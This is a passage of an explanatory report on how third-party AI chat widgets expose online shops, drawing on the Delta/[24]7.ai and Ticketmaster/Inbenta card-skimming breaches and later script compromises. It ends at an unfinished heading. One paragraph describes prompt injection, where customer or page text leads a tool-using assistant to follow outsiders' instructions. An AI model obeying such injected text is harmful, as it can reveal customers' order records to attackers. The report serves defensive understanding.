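# AI chat assistants from outside vendors as a security risk to online shops

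## What is an embedded AI assistant, and what can it see?

An embedded AI assistant is a chat box on a website that answers visitors' questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Online shops use these assistants to answer questions about products, deliveries and returns without needing staff to reply. The merchant (the business that runs the shop and decides what its pages load) can build one, but a small merchant more often gets it from an outside company, called a vendor, and adds it by pasting a short piece of code into the shop's pages. This code makes the customer's browser fetch a JavaScript program from the vendor's server and run it as part of the shop's page. Web developers call such a program a third-party script. The chat box and the vendor code that puts it on the page together make up the widget.

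Chat widgets are older than language models. For years they connected customers to human agents or to simple bots with fixed replies, and many still do, using much the same infrastructure. Adding a language model involves another company in the conversation and introduces a program that can act on what it reads.

### The path of one question

A hypothetical online shop sells reading lamps. A logged-in customer is looking at one and wants to know whether Monday's order has shipped.

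The vendor receives data before the customer types anything. The shop's page links to the vendor's script, so the customer's browser requests it from the vendor's server. That request gives the vendor the customer's IP address and normally the shop's web address. Once running, the script can gather page context, meaning whatever the page's web address, text, form fields, basket and login reveal.

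When the customer presses send, the browser sends the question either to the shop's own server or to the chatbot vendor's. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) installed 17 chatbot plugins on a test site and watched their network traffic. Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. These use the shop's server, which calls the company that runs the language model (OpenAI, for example) with a key that the merchant pays for. The other ten are commercial products that fit any website. They use the vendor's server, which calls the model provider.

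Whichever server calls the model provider, it sends much more than the question. A language model works from the text it receives, so the server adds the merchant's standing instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation and some information about the shop. Eight of the 17 plugins keep some or all of the earlier messages in the customer's browser and send them with each new question. The rest leave them with the shop, the vendor or the model provider, or hold them in an open connection. To supply the shop information, most of the plugins turn the shop's pages and documents into a searchable database and pick out passages that match the question. They usually rent that database from another company, most often OpenAI or the search service Pinecone. At least one WordPress plugin can also copy the text of the page the customer has open into the model's input, so the provider receives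 whatever that page shows.

The lamp customer's question takes another step because the answer is in the shop's order records. Many of the plugins now let the model call tools, which are functions such as looking up an order, searching the web or booking an appointment. The model outputs a request for the order lookup, and the server runs it, typically with an access token, a digital key that lets one service read or change data in another without a password. The result then goes to the model provider so that the model can use the order's status in its answer. If the record includes a name and a delivery address, the provider gets those too. The answer returns to the browser by the same route, and the plugin's dashboard usually keeps a log of the question and answer for the merchant.

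So after a query about one parcel, the vendor can hold the conversation and perhaps the token, and the model provider can hold a copy of the order record. If the shop's own server makes the call, the vendor need not receive the conversation. But the merchant still runs outside code. A WordPress plugin is someone else's program running on the shop's server, and such plugins have a long history of security flaws.

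Small merchants have a practical reason to let a vendor call the model for them. Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites in September 2024 and found a visible chatbot on 162, of which 125 worked. Of the 37 that failed, 30 were on shops that call the model themselves, and the most common fault was an exhausted OpenAI quota. The commercial plugins are also spreading faster, growing from 6,883 sites in August 2024 to 12,208 in April 2025, while the WordPress plugins grew from 3,534 to 5,266. The study excluded larger suppliers such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, whose systems may work differently internally.

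### Why a script can read the page and a frame cannot

Browsers keep websites apart by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin roughly as the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read a page from another. A dubious site open in one tab therefore cannot read a bank statement open in another.

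Newcomers often assume that the vendor's script, having come from the vendor's server, counts as the vendor's for this purpose. It does not. The browser runs an included script "with the privileges of the document", in Barth's words, so the script has the shop's origin for as long as it runs in the shop's page. It can read the page's text, watch the form fields and change what the customer sees. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, describes the same rule and one of its consequences: third-party scripts in the main page can read and write the site's own cookies. (Cookies that the shop's server has closed to scripts are an exception.)

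A merchant cannot easily limit the chat script to part of a page, such as letting it see the product description but not the address form, because browsers do not isolate the parts of an origin from each other. Barth warns protocol designers that withholding a privilege from one resource in an origin is ineffective, because that resource can usually obtain the privilege anyway. The same-origin policy also restricts reading data from other origins much more than sending data to them. Sending is allowed by default, so a script that has read something in the shop's page can send it to a server elsewhere.

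An iframe, by contrast, is a page shown inside another page, and it keeps its own origin. According to Google's web.dev guide *Same-origin policy*, a site may embed a frame from another origin, but JavaScript in the outer page cannot read the document inside. The one exception, according to the programming tutorial javascript.info (2022), is that the outer page can change the frame's address, though it cannot read it. If the chat box sits in a frame from the vendor's origin, code in the frame cannot read the lamp shop's page, and scripts in the shop's page cannot read the chat.

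Many widgets appear to have this separation but have only half of it. The commercial plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested connect to a site through JavaScript, and chat interfaces often sit inside iframes. In this common arrangement, the merchant pastes a script into the shop's page, and the script creates an iframe that holds the conversation. The script stays in the page and can do anything the page's own code can do. This access has legitimate uses, such as drawing the chat button and telling the chat which product the customer is viewing by posting a message into the frame, a channel browsers provide for communication across origins. A merchant who finds the chat box in an iframe therefore knows very little about what the vendor could read until they check whether the vendor also has a script in the page.

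The vendor's script may also load scripts from other companies. *Third Parties*, a chapter of the HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, reports that the median chain of inclusion was three deep, which means that third parties commonly load further third parties. Any script that the vendor's code adds to the shop's page gets the same privileges as the vendor's own.

The table below applies these rules to the lamp shop, assuming that the merchant loads the chat script directly on every page and has set no browser rules to restrict it. The table lists what the script could read, which may be more than a given vendor's script actually reads.

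| Page | What a directly included chat script could read | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | The lamp on view, search terms, the basket, the customer's name if the page greets them, cookies open to scripts | Pages from other origins in other tabs |
| Account page | Name, email, phone number, delivery addresses, past orders, and anything the customer types, including a new password | The stored password and full card numbers, if the shop's server never sends them to the browser |
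| Checkout with the shop's own card fields | Name, address, order total, and the card number, expiry date and security code as the customer types them | Very little that the customer enters |
| Checkout with card fields in the payment company's iframe | Name, address, order total, and the fact that a payment frame is present | The card details typed inside the frame |

Moving the card fields into the payment company's frame stops the script from reading the card number, but the script can still read everything else on the checkout page. It also controls the page around the frame and can change the frame's address, so the protection works only if the customer sees the genuine frame.

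Leaving the chat off sensitive pages helps less than the table might suggest. The product page and account page share an origin, and Barth notes that a script can access every resource in its origin. While the customer is logged in, a script on the product page could therefore request the account page in the background and read the reply. Leaving the script off the page where customers type their card details does more to protect those details, since they normally exist only in that page.

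### Three separate exposures

The lamp customer's question passed through several parties. Three kinds of failure can occur along the way, and each needs separate treatment because a control against one may not address the others.

The exposure listed in the table is the vendor's code running in the page. If someone alters that script, every customer who loads a page with the widget runs the altered version, including the great majority who never open the chat. The attacker would likely steal whatever customers type while the altered script is in place, and card details are the obvious target. Stealing card or personal details as a customer enters them is called skimming.

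An attacker can steal data and keys from the vendor without altering the script or using the customer's browser, so the shop's pages would look the same. The vendor of a commercial plugin may store months of conversations and, for tools such as order lookup, access tokens for the merchant's other systems. If the shop's own server calls the model instead, the merchant holds the equivalent logs and keys. This removes the plugin vendor as a target, but a small business then has to protect them itself.

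The newest risk comes from the model's own behaviour. Text from a customer, or from a page the assistant has read, can lead a language model to follow instructions from someone other than the people who set it up. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is the focus of Kaya and colleagues' study of the 17 plugins. The damage depends heavily on which tools the assistant has. One that can open order records can reveal much more than one that can only talk about lamps.

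Only this last exposure requires a language model. A live chat staffed entirely by people puts the same kind of script in the page and keeps the same kind of archive on the vendor's servers, so compromises of chat vendors from before ChatGPT are still relevant to AI assistants.

### How many sites carry chat widgets

Chat widgets appear on a low single-digit percentage of websites, though the available counts measure slightly different things. The newest, *Third-party provider categories and the Core Web Vitals* (Karel, 2026), found live chat and support widgets on 2.9% of the 209,717 sites in a November web-performance crawl, or about 6,000 sites. That figure includes both staffed and automated chat.

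Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026), in *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, visited sites from Algeria, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States and looked for "AI-assistance" scripts. Between 1.60% and 2.11% of globally popular sites loaded one, as did 2.45% to 7.8% of the country versions of global sites, such as a brand's German or Emirati address. Their examples include a pay-later checkout assistant and a tool that personalises pages, so the category is too broad to serve as a count of chatbots. Kaya and colleagues count only sites with language-model chatbots, but their count is too narrow because it covers just 17 particular plugins. They found 17,474 such sites by April 2025, and shops made up roughly a tenth of the sites in their August 2024 list.

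All of these counts miss assistants that leave no recognisable trace in the browser. Some site-building platforms handle the AI part of a general chat feature on their own servers, where a crawler cannot detect it.

Most popular websites load third-party scripts. Chouaki and colleagues found at least one on 92.7% of globally popular sites and on 77.0% of sites popular mainly within one country. The globally popular sites had a median of 75 such scripts from four outside domains. For most merchants, then, a chat widget adds to the exposure that analytics and advertising code already create. This is a reason not to exaggerate the widget's risk or judge a shop's safety by its chat vendor alone.

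### What the widgets collect

There is little direct evidence on what chat widgets collect, and some of it is old. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web-based Chatbots* (Waheed, Ikram and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study. It searched a list of the million most popular websites for five vendors' widgets (Drift, HubSpot, Intercom, LiveChat and Tidio) and found them on 13,515 sites. More than two-thirds of the 40,220 cookies it attributed to the chat frames were for tracking, analytics or advertising. Almost all of Drift's cookies were for tracking, while a little under half of Intercom's were essential to the service. The crawl found no cookies from LiveChat or Tidio.

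The same study counted outside domains in the frames. The top domain on the list is w3.org, home of the web's technical standards, whose address appears as a label in a lot of ordinary page markup. Many of those 8,061 entries therefore probably involved no data transfer. It is harder to explain this way why HubSpot's frames named 145 different outside domains and Intercom's only one. Waheed and colleagues examined only the frames, the confined part of the widget, so their results don't show what the script outside the frames could read.

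Later work measured how third-party scripts of all kinds handle what people type. Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, used an automated browser to visit 15,000 sites and fill in forms without submitting them. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the entered text, including encoded and scrambled versions. Third-party scripts listened for keystrokes on 38.52% of the sites. On at least 3.18% of the sites, they sent captured text to an outside server before anyone had pressed a button. Third parties collected form input by other means, such as reading the fields directly, on 14.5% of the sites.

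Sending text early does not prove bad intent, since the same test flags Google's site-search box, which transmits letters as the customer types to suggest results. The findings name one chat vendor, Intercom, and code from its domain sent form text on 0.17% of sites. Munir and colleagues do not say whether that text came from the chat box, where sending it is the purpose, or from another field on the page. Their results show that third parties routinely use the access described in the table, mostly for commercial ends.

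Information can also leak from the chat to other scripts on the page. Munir and colleagues review earlier research that found session-replay scripts, which record a visit so that the site's owner can play it back, collecting visitors' chats on hospital websites. Two studies of standalone AI chat services found similar ways for chats to leak. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found Microsoft's session-replay tool on four services, where it can capture both question and answer because the conversation is part of the page. It also found that five services, including Claude and Gemini, put the user's prompt or a keyword from it into the page's title, where other companies' tags collected it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that advertising and analytics code collects such information even on platforms whose privacy notices rule out selling or sharing data for targeted advertising, and suggests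 that the operators had not fully accounted for what the added code gathers by default.

The rates from those studies do not apply to shop widgets, which are not standalone services, but the mechanism is the same. Every analytics and advertising script the merchant has installed can read a chat box drawn directly into the lamp shop's page, but not one in a frame loaded from the vendor's origin.

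## What happened when chat vendors' scripts were altered?

In 2017 and 2018, attackers changed the code of two chat vendors, [24]7.ai and Inbenta, and used it to copy payment card details on their clients' websites. Most of what is public about the [24]7.ai breach comes from one client, the airline Delta. The Inbenta breach is much better documented because the UK's data-protection regulator investigated it for more than two years and published a 73-page account with a chronology.

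### Seventeen days at [24]7.ai

[24]7.ai provided online chat for Delta and many other companies. In Delta Air Lines' *Information on [24]7.ai Cyber Incident* (2018), the airline told customers that malware had been present in the vendor's software from 26 September to 12 October 2017. The malware may have exposed the name, address, card number, expiry date and security code of anyone who typed card details into Delta's desktop website during those 17 days. Delta said the malware did not reach passport or frequent-flyer information and did not affect its phone app or mobile site.

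The malware could collect card details from a purchase on any page of the desktop site, whether or not the customer used the chat.

When customers paid with a saved card, Delta Wallet filled it in automatically and showed only a masked number. Delta explained that the malware could collect only what was on the screen, so it got nothing usable from these customers. This protection works only if the merchant's server never sends the full number to the browser.

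Delta estimated that the malware had potentially exposed the data of several hundred thousand customers. The department-store chain Sears, which also used [24]7.ai, put its figure at under 100,000 cards. Delta believed it had identified the purchases at risk fairly precisely, but it could not say whether anyone had actually taken the details. Skimming often leaves this doubt because the stolen copy can go straight from the customer's browser to the attacker, without passing through the merchant's servers or appearing in their logs.

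[24]7.ai contained the breach on 12 October 2017 but did not tell Delta until 28 March 2018, five and a half months later. Delta then responded fairly quickly. It opened an information page on 5 April, offered two years of free credit monitoring, and sent letters such as its *Notice of Data Breach* (2018), dated 11 April. By then, anyone holding the stolen details had had the whole winter to use them, while cardholders had no particular reason to check their statements.

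Customers filed a proposed class action against both companies that June, according to *Delta Air Lines, Online Chat Provider Facing Class Action Over Fall 2017* (2018). Delta sued the vendor in August 2019. Its complaint alleged that a hacker exploited weak user authentication to get into [24]7.ai's systems and that the breach may have affected up to 825,000 Delta customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delta Air Lines Sues Tech Company Over 2017 Customer Data Breach* (2019).

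The complaint also describes how Delta chose the vendor. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Delta Sues Vendor for Causing Data Breach* (2019), Delta asked for bids in early 2017, [24]7.ai sent in a proposal after the deadline, and Delta checked the vendor's data security before going ahead. This is Delta's account, and the vendor had not yet answered it. If it is accurate, a large airline's vetting failed to prevent a breach that began within months.

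### How a chatbot got onto Ticketmaster's payment page

The ticket seller Ticketmaster ran a chatbot from Inbenta Technologies on its UK site and several of its other international sites. The bot analysed a customer's question and picked out help articles that seemed to answer it. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2020) from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Inbenta kept the bot's JavaScript on its own servers, and each customer's browser fetched it from there. Inbenta could therefore change the script at any time without Ticketmaster approving or seeing the change.

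Ticketmaster put the bot on various pages, including the one where customers typed their card details. It told the ICO that the bot was a critical part of the customer's journey, that people needed quick help when paying, and that other companies did the same. Because the bot was not meant to handle card data, Ticketmaster did not ask Inbenta whether it would apply PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard.

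Ticketmaster was thinking about the bot's purpose rather than the danger of what its script could access. Rapid7 (2018), a company that sells security products, pointed out after the breach that the script could access card transactions.

On 10 February 2018 an attacker added malicious code to the script on Inbenta's servers. The code copied what customers submitted through forms and sent it to the attacker. Ticketmaster later told the ICO that the code could capture names, addresses, email addresses, full card numbers, security codes, and Ticketmaster usernames and passwords. As with Delta, customers did not need to open the chat to be exposed, since the bot was active by default on some pages.

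### Eleven weeks of warnings

Banks noticed the problem first. On 6 April about 50 customers of Monzo, a British app-based bank, reported fraud on their accounts. Monzo found that 70% of them had shopped at Ticketmaster, compared with 0.8% of all its customers. Monzo could at first reach only Ticketmaster's customer-service team, but the two companies met on 12 April.

Four days later Monzo supplied what it called "smoking gun" proof. On 7 March a customer buying tickets mistyped a card's expiry date, and the payment failed. On 12 March someone attempted a fraudulent payment with the same card and the same wrong date. A thief who had taken the details from another shop, or from a list of successful payments, would almost certainly have had the right date, so the details must have come from what the customer typed into Ticketmaster's site.

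According to Monzo, Ticketmaster replied on 19 April that an internal investigation had found no breach and that no other bank was reporting a similar pattern. Monzo decided to replace 6,000 cards that customers had used at Ticketmaster, and soon saw fraud fall sharply. Also on 19 April, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told Ticketmaster about suspected fraud on 198 accounts, all of which had been used to buy from the company. Barclays, Mastercard and American Express raised concerns within the next week. On 1 May the Commonwealth Bank sent data on 1,756 defrauded Mastercard users, all recent customers of Ticketmaster's Australian site.

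Ticketmaster hired four forensic firms in early May, but a Twitter user found the cause before they did. On 6 May the user told Ticketmaster New Zealand that Inbenta was serving two versions of the script from two servers and that one was infected. Three days later Ticketmaster replied, "this is not a virus, it's the help widget". The user wrote back that the file had an extra line that sent information to an outside website, and that the Inbenta files on other companies' sites did not have this line. The next day Visa told Ticketmaster that malicious third-party content could be causing the fraud.

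Ticketmaster then asked Inbenta about the code. Inbenta replied on 15 May that it had fixed the problem, which it blamed on a "bad deployment of the code". Ticketmaster's staff asked why a line of the code was sending data abroad, and admitted "we are not techs". On 22 May they reported that the malicious code was back. On 30 May Inbenta said that Ticketmaster's bot was an old build, which was why "some suspicious code is injected there". When customers' antivirus programs flagged the site, Ticketmaster's security team wrote in an internal email that, at worst, hackers had got into Inbenta and were using it to serve malicious content to Ticketmaster's users. Inbenta told Ticketmaster on 6 June that the antivirus warning was a mistake.

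The forensic firms searched 117 terabytes of data and on 8 June reported no sign of malware. According to Ticketmaster, they advised it to "discontinue the hunt". The ICO blames the instructions that Ticketmaster gave the firms. Until 6 June the instructions covered only the Australian problem, and at first only computers running Microsoft Windows, which left out third-party scripts. A search of Ticketmaster's own systems was also unlikely to find the code because, as Ticketmaster later stressed, the chatbot was never stored on those systems or loaded from them.

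On the evening of 22 June, Barclaycard reported about 37,000 cases of known fraud. The next day Ticketmaster ran a payment through its own UK page and saw some of the data going to a foreign domain that turned out to be the attacker's. It disabled the chatbot that day, and in France the day after. By the ICO's count, Ticketmaster ran this test about nine weeks after Monzo's warning. That was about ten weeks after the meeting on 12 April.

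An earlier test might have missed the code. Some customers were receiving the clean version of the script, and Inbenta had reported at least one fix, so a single test payment on the wrong day could have looked normal. The ICO says only that earlier monitoring would have made discovery more likely. But the test was simple, and Ticketmaster could have repeated it every day.

### Who lost data, and what it cost

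Ticketmaster's first public notice, *Information About Data Security Incident by Third-Party Supplier*, says that the breach may have affected only certain UK customers. But Ticketmaster emailed everyone who had bought or tried to buy tickets on the affected sites between 10 February and 23 June. The ICO puts their number at 9.4 million in the European Economic Area, including about 1.5 million in the UK.

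That number is an upper limit on the victims, and the count of stolen cards is far lower. Barclays told the ICO that the breach had compromised around 60,000 cards. The ICO's press release, reproduced in WiredGov's *ICO fines Ticketmaster UK Limited £1.25million for failing to protect customers' payment*, describes these as cards with known fraud. Monzo's figure of 6,000 is not comparable because it counts cards the bank replaced as a precaution. Neither figure includes other banks' cards. Around 997 people complained to Ticketmaster of financial loss or distress.

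Ticketmaster argued that the ICO should reduce the penalty because few cards turned out to be compromised relative to the number of transactions. The ICO gave this argument little weight, reasoning that the proportion was probably low because the attack was intermittent, not because of anything Ticketmaster had done.

The ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million in November 2020. It had proposed £1.5 million but reduced the fine because of the pandemic, which had stopped most live events. The fine covers only the last four weeks of the breach, from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force. The maximum under the earlier law was £500,000, according to the trade publication Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*. Ticketmaster's legal costs from the breach were larger than the fine, at almost £4 million in its UK accounts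 for 2018 alone.

### Could Ticketmaster have seen it coming?

Ticketmaster's main defence was that this kind of attack was new. It had chosen a reputable specialist company, and its contract required software free of malware. It argued that nobody could reasonably have expected criminals to reach its customers through a trusted supplier's servers, and it accused the ICO of hindsight bias.

The ICO accepted that it had to judge Ticketmaster by what the company knew or could reasonably have known at the time, and it listed twelve publications as evidence of that. Their value varies. Several are general warnings from government agencies about attacks on suppliers, one deals mostly with a different attack that exploits flaws in the website's own code, and one came out in May 2018, when the breach was already under way. Ticketmaster objected to the publications' origins, dates and lack of detail.

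But some of the twelve closely match what happened. A 2014 blog post about an Australian bank's site warned that outside companies could change their scripts at any time without the bank's knowledge. In 2015 someone asked on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, whether third-party scripts could steal card details from a form, and was told that they could. In 2017 the security company Detectify described how an attacker who hacked the host of a script could take control of every site that included it. A company of Ticketmaster's size, with its own application security team, could be expected to know about risks that programmers were discussing on public forums.

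Ticketmaster also cited a warning about such attacks that Visa published in July 2018, a month after the breach ended. It argued that Visa would not have needed to publish the warning if merchants had already understood the danger. The ICO replied that Visa's advice was consistent with what others had published earlier.

The twelve items do not include the [24]7.ai breach, although it is the closest precedent. Delta opened its public page about that breach on 5 April 2018, a week before Ticketmaster met Monzo and seven weeks before the start of the period covered by the fine. By May, Ticketmaster could have read about another chat vendor's code exposing card details on another large company's website, whatever it could have known in February.

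The ICO found that Ticketmaster had also neglected its existing obligations. The version of PCI DSS then in force applied to every component included in or connected to the systems that handle card data, so it covered a chatbot on the payment page. Ticketmaster had not assessed the risk of putting the chatbot there, did not check each year whether Inbenta complied with the standard, and had no contract terms specifically about card data security. It vetted Inbenta in 2013 and not again until 2018, completing the second review while the malicious code was live. Inbenta held a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but the ICO gave it little weight because that standard does not directly cover software development.

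### Which measures were available?

The ICO considered several measures that Ticketmaster could have used. The table sets out each side's position.

| Measure | Ticketmaster's position | The ICO's view |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot off the payment page | Customers needed help at that point | Taking a payment does not require a chatbot, and removing it was no great burden |
| Subresource Integrity (SRI), a browser check that refuses a script whose contents have changed | Unworkable, because every change by Inbenta would require an update | Appropriate; Ticketmaster did not know how often Inbenta made changes and could not show that it had formally considered SRI |
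| Put the chatbot in an iframe | The contract forbidding malware was an alternative | A contract does not give comparable protection |
| Content Security Policy (CSP), browser rules on which scripts may load and where data may go | Not in place; added after the breach | Available, with SRI or without it |
| Host the script on Ticketmaster's own servers | Not done | Available, though letting Inbenta host it could be acceptable alongside other measures |

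Keeping the chatbot off the payment page costs the least of these measures and has the strongest case. After the breach, Ticketmaster removed every third-party script from that page except Google Analytics. The ICO says leaving the bot off the page from the start would have removed the risk. That is right for card details typed there, but the malicious code could also capture usernames and passwords, which customers could type on other pages where the bot was running.

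The argument over SRI is less settled. Ticketmaster was right that SRI is difficult to use with scripts that change often, and the ICO did not show that it would have worked smoothly with Inbenta's script. The ICO relied more on Ticketmaster never having looked into the question. If a company could not use SRI, the ICO expected it to explain why and show that it had considered the alternatives. Ticketmaster also conceded that SRI would have benefited more than half of its customers, presumably those whose browsers supported it at the time.

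The ICO required Ticketmaster to assess the risk of running a third-party script on its payment page and to have some way of noticing harmful changes. It did not expect the company to examine the chatbot's source code, and it did not say that the GDPR forbids third-party scripts.

### Inbenta's answer

Inbenta blamed Ticketmaster for the breach. TechCentral.ie's *Ticketmaster scrambles to notify users after data breach* quotes a statement by Inbenta's chief executive, Jordi Torras, who traced the breach to a single piece of JavaScript that Inbenta had customised for Ticketmaster. He said Ticketmaster had put the script on its payments page "without notifying our team", and that Inbenta would have advised against this because of the greater risk. Finextra's *Ticketmaster confirms data breach three months after warning from banks* quotes the same statement, in which Torras also said that the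 code was not in any of Inbenta's products or its other clients' installations. The Twitter user who found the extra line had independently said much the same about other companies' files.

The claim that Inbenta did not know about the payment page is more doubtful. Ticketmaster gave the ICO emails that the ICO believed showed Inbenta probably did know. The ICO declined to decide whether Torras's statement was true, because Ticketmaster was responsible for its own payment page either way.

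Inbenta also said that Ticketmaster notified it on 23 June that customers' data might have been compromised. By then the two companies had been writing to each other about malicious code for six weeks, though Inbenta's claim may be literally correct. Ticketmaster alleges that Inbenta knew of a possible compromise as early as 20 February. If so, Inbenta's script stayed on the payment page for four months after Inbenta knew.

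Ticketmaster argued that Inbenta's false assurances had caused the breach. The ICO accepted that some of Inbenta's answers were false or inaccurate but thought they mattered little, since banks, Visa and the Twitter user had all told Ticketmaster otherwise. That reasoning is persuasive for the weeks after 6 May. Before then, Ticketmaster had strong evidence of a problem with its site, but apparently nobody had yet drawn its attention to the chatbot.

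### How the legal cases ended

Ticketmaster appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. According to *Ticketmaster's High Court ticket to ride* (2021), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, Ticketmaster denied that it had broken the GDPR and argued that, even if it had, the attack was unforeseeable and Inbenta was at fault.

Some 795 customers were already suing Ticketmaster in the High Court, where Ticketmaster and Inbenta had also brought claims against each other. The tribunal put the appeal on hold until that case finished. Inbenta was not a party to the appeal, and the tribunal wanted the High Court to hear both companies' evidence first, according to *'Stayin' Appeals' by the FTTGees* on the barristers' blog Panopticon.

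That hearing never took place. By early 2022 more than 1,000 customers had joined the claim, and in February Simmons & Simmons' *Ticketmaster settles class action for 2018 data breach* (2022) reported that Ticketmaster had settled it. The claimants' lawyers, quoted in Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster settles breach payout but denies liability*, said the company denied liability and the terms were confidential. In April, Clark's *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case* (2022) reported that Ticketmaster and Inbenta had also settled with each other. About a month later, according to Decision Marketing, Ticketmaster dropped its appeal and paid the full £1.25 million.

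The ICO's decision therefore stands, but no judge has tested its reasoning on foreseeability or SRI. The dispute over what Inbenta knew also ended without a public ruling.

### What applies to AI assistants today

Both attacks worked through the altered script, regardless of what answered customers' questions. Inbenta's bot matched questions to help articles, but the script would have copied the same card numbers if trained staff or a modern language model had been answering instead. The commercial chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tested also connect to the merchant's site through the vendor's JavaScript, so someone who altered one of those scripts could do what the attackers did in 2017 and 2018, even if the chatbot used a better model or one that resists prompt injection.

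Stealing card numbers this way may be harder now. Delta's and Ticketmaster's customers typed their card details into forms that the chat vendor's code could read. If the card fields are in the payment company's iframe instead, an attacker would have to replace the iframe with a fake one, which is easier to notice than silent copying from a form.

An attack on a widget used by small shops could also spread further than the Inbenta breach, in which the attacker altered a script made for one client. Small merchants are more likely to use a vendor's standard script, and an attacker who changed a script shared by thousands of shops would reach all of their customers at once. The [24]7.ai breach was closer to this, since it affected both Delta and Sears.

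In both cases, the attackers wanted what customers typed into the page, and they got it without using any link between the chat service and the merchant's other systems. Neither case provides evidence about stolen conversations or about access tokens that let an assistant look up orders.

Small merchants would probably find such an attack harder to detect than Ticketmaster did. Monzo spotted the pattern because dozens of its defrauded customers had one well-known company in common. If an attacker skimmed the same number of cards across a thousand small shops, each bank might see only one or two victims per shop, too few for any shop to stand out. The shops would have the chat vendor in common, but its name does not appear on card statements. A small merchant would then depend largely on the vendor to discover and report the problem, as Delta did for five and a half months.

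## How do trusted scripts from other kinds of vendor turn malicious?

Since the Ticketmaster breach, attackers have altered scripts from other kinds of vendor, including those that sell advertising measurement, product reviews, pop-up forms and page testing. None of these vendors sold an AI assistant, but merchants added their scripts to the page the same way they would add a chat widget, and the browser gave the scripts the same access.

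Attackers have gained control of trusted scripts in different ways. The Polyfill script got a new owner when its web domain was sold. In 2026 attackers tampered with the delivery of scripts from AppsFlyer, Okendo and OptinMonster, and that November someone exploited a flaw in Optimizely's customer accounts.

News reports about such an attack often lead with the number of sites that use the vendor's product. Far fewer sites may have served malicious code, and neither number measures how many people lost money.

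### Polyfill: the domain gets a new owner

A polyfill is code that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. For years, web developers could get polyfills free by linking to a service at polyfill.io, which sent each visitor's browser the ones it needed. In February 2024 a Chinese company called Funnull bought the domain, along with the project's account on the code-sharing site GitHub. From then on, every site that still linked to the service ran whatever code Funnull chose to send.

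The sale was public knowledge, and Andrew Betts, who had created the original service, immediately told site owners to remove the script. The network companies Cloudflare and Fastly offered safe copies, but many sites left the link in place. On 25 June the security company Sansec reported that more than 100,000 sites used the script and that it was sending some visitors on phones to a betting site. The domain's registrar shut the domain off within days.

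The 100,000 figure is the number of sites that linked to the service. The malicious code acted only on some phone users, so many visitors to those sites would have noticed nothing, and the figure is a poor guide to how many people lost money. The date the redirects began is unclear, though Funnull had owned the domain for only about four months when it went offline. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, mainly for its role in investment scams, and also cited its changes to the code.

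Site owners had decided to trust one group of developers, often years earlier, and the sale passed that trust to a company they had never heard of, so the company didn't need to break into anything. A merchant who vetted the script carefully when adding it would have been as exposed as one who had not.

### AppsFlyer, Okendo and OptinMonster: tampering with delivery

A vendor's script depends on several systems to reach the customer's browser. The vendor stores the file, a network of servers around the world usually keeps copies of it, and the internet's address system directs the browser to one of those servers. Someone who takes over any of these systems can change what the browser receives, even if the vendor is honest.

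Attackers tampered with the delivery of several vendors' scripts in the first half of 2026. In March they targeted the scripts of AppsFlyer, which companies use to see which adverts bring in customers. They did the same in May to Okendo Reviews, which collects and displays customers' product reviews, and in June to OptinMonster and two of its sister products. OptinMonster makes pop-up forms that invite visitors to join a mailing list.

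A small shop is much more likely to buy a review tool or pop-up form than an airline chat system like [24]7.ai's. These tools have no reason to handle card numbers, so a merchant could easily judge their risk by their purpose, as Ticketmaster mistakenly did with Inbenta's chatbot. The risk depends on which pages load the script and what customers type there.

### Optimizely: one day in November

The largest of the recent cases began in the early hours of 16 November 2026 and involved Optimizely. The company sells a service called Web Experimentation, which lets companies show different versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. In *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites*, Greig (2026) quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck as saying that companies use the tool so their teams can change a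 live website without a code release.

Each Optimizely customer's site loads its own script, called a snippet. The snippet contains Optimizely's code, the customer's experiments and an optional field for custom code, which the customer writes in Optimizely's dashboard and which runs on every page that loads the snippet. *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* (Helme, 2026), the most detailed account of the attack, reports that the attacker wrote into this field and changed nothing else. Scott Helme works for Report URI, which sells monitoring of website scripts.

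The altered snippets came from Optimizely's usual address with its genuine certificate. Customers who deliver the snippet through their own domain were not protected either, because its contents still came from the same Optimizely project. The ICO had listed hosting the script on Ticketmaster's own servers as one measure the company could have taken. Self-hosting helps only if the merchant keeps a fixed copy and decides when to update it.

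#### What the code was for

The code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses with the attacker's own, so that customers' payments would go to the attacker. It also stole payment card details, cookies and screenshots. On iPhones and iPads, it led to two exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, which use flaws in a device's software to take it over.

This last purpose put a different group of people at risk. Skimming harms customers who type something, but Greig notes that DarkSword can infect a phone when its owner merely visits the page. It is uncertain whether that happened in this case. According to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026), Report URI had not reported any iPhones being taken over.

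The attacker was apparently still building the code during the attack. Helme dates the first version of the main program to 08:10 UTC, almost four hours after the first altered snippet, and describes that version as a tool for swapping wallet addresses. If the attacker added the card skimmer later in the day, cards were at risk for only part of the attack.

#### Seventeen and a half hours

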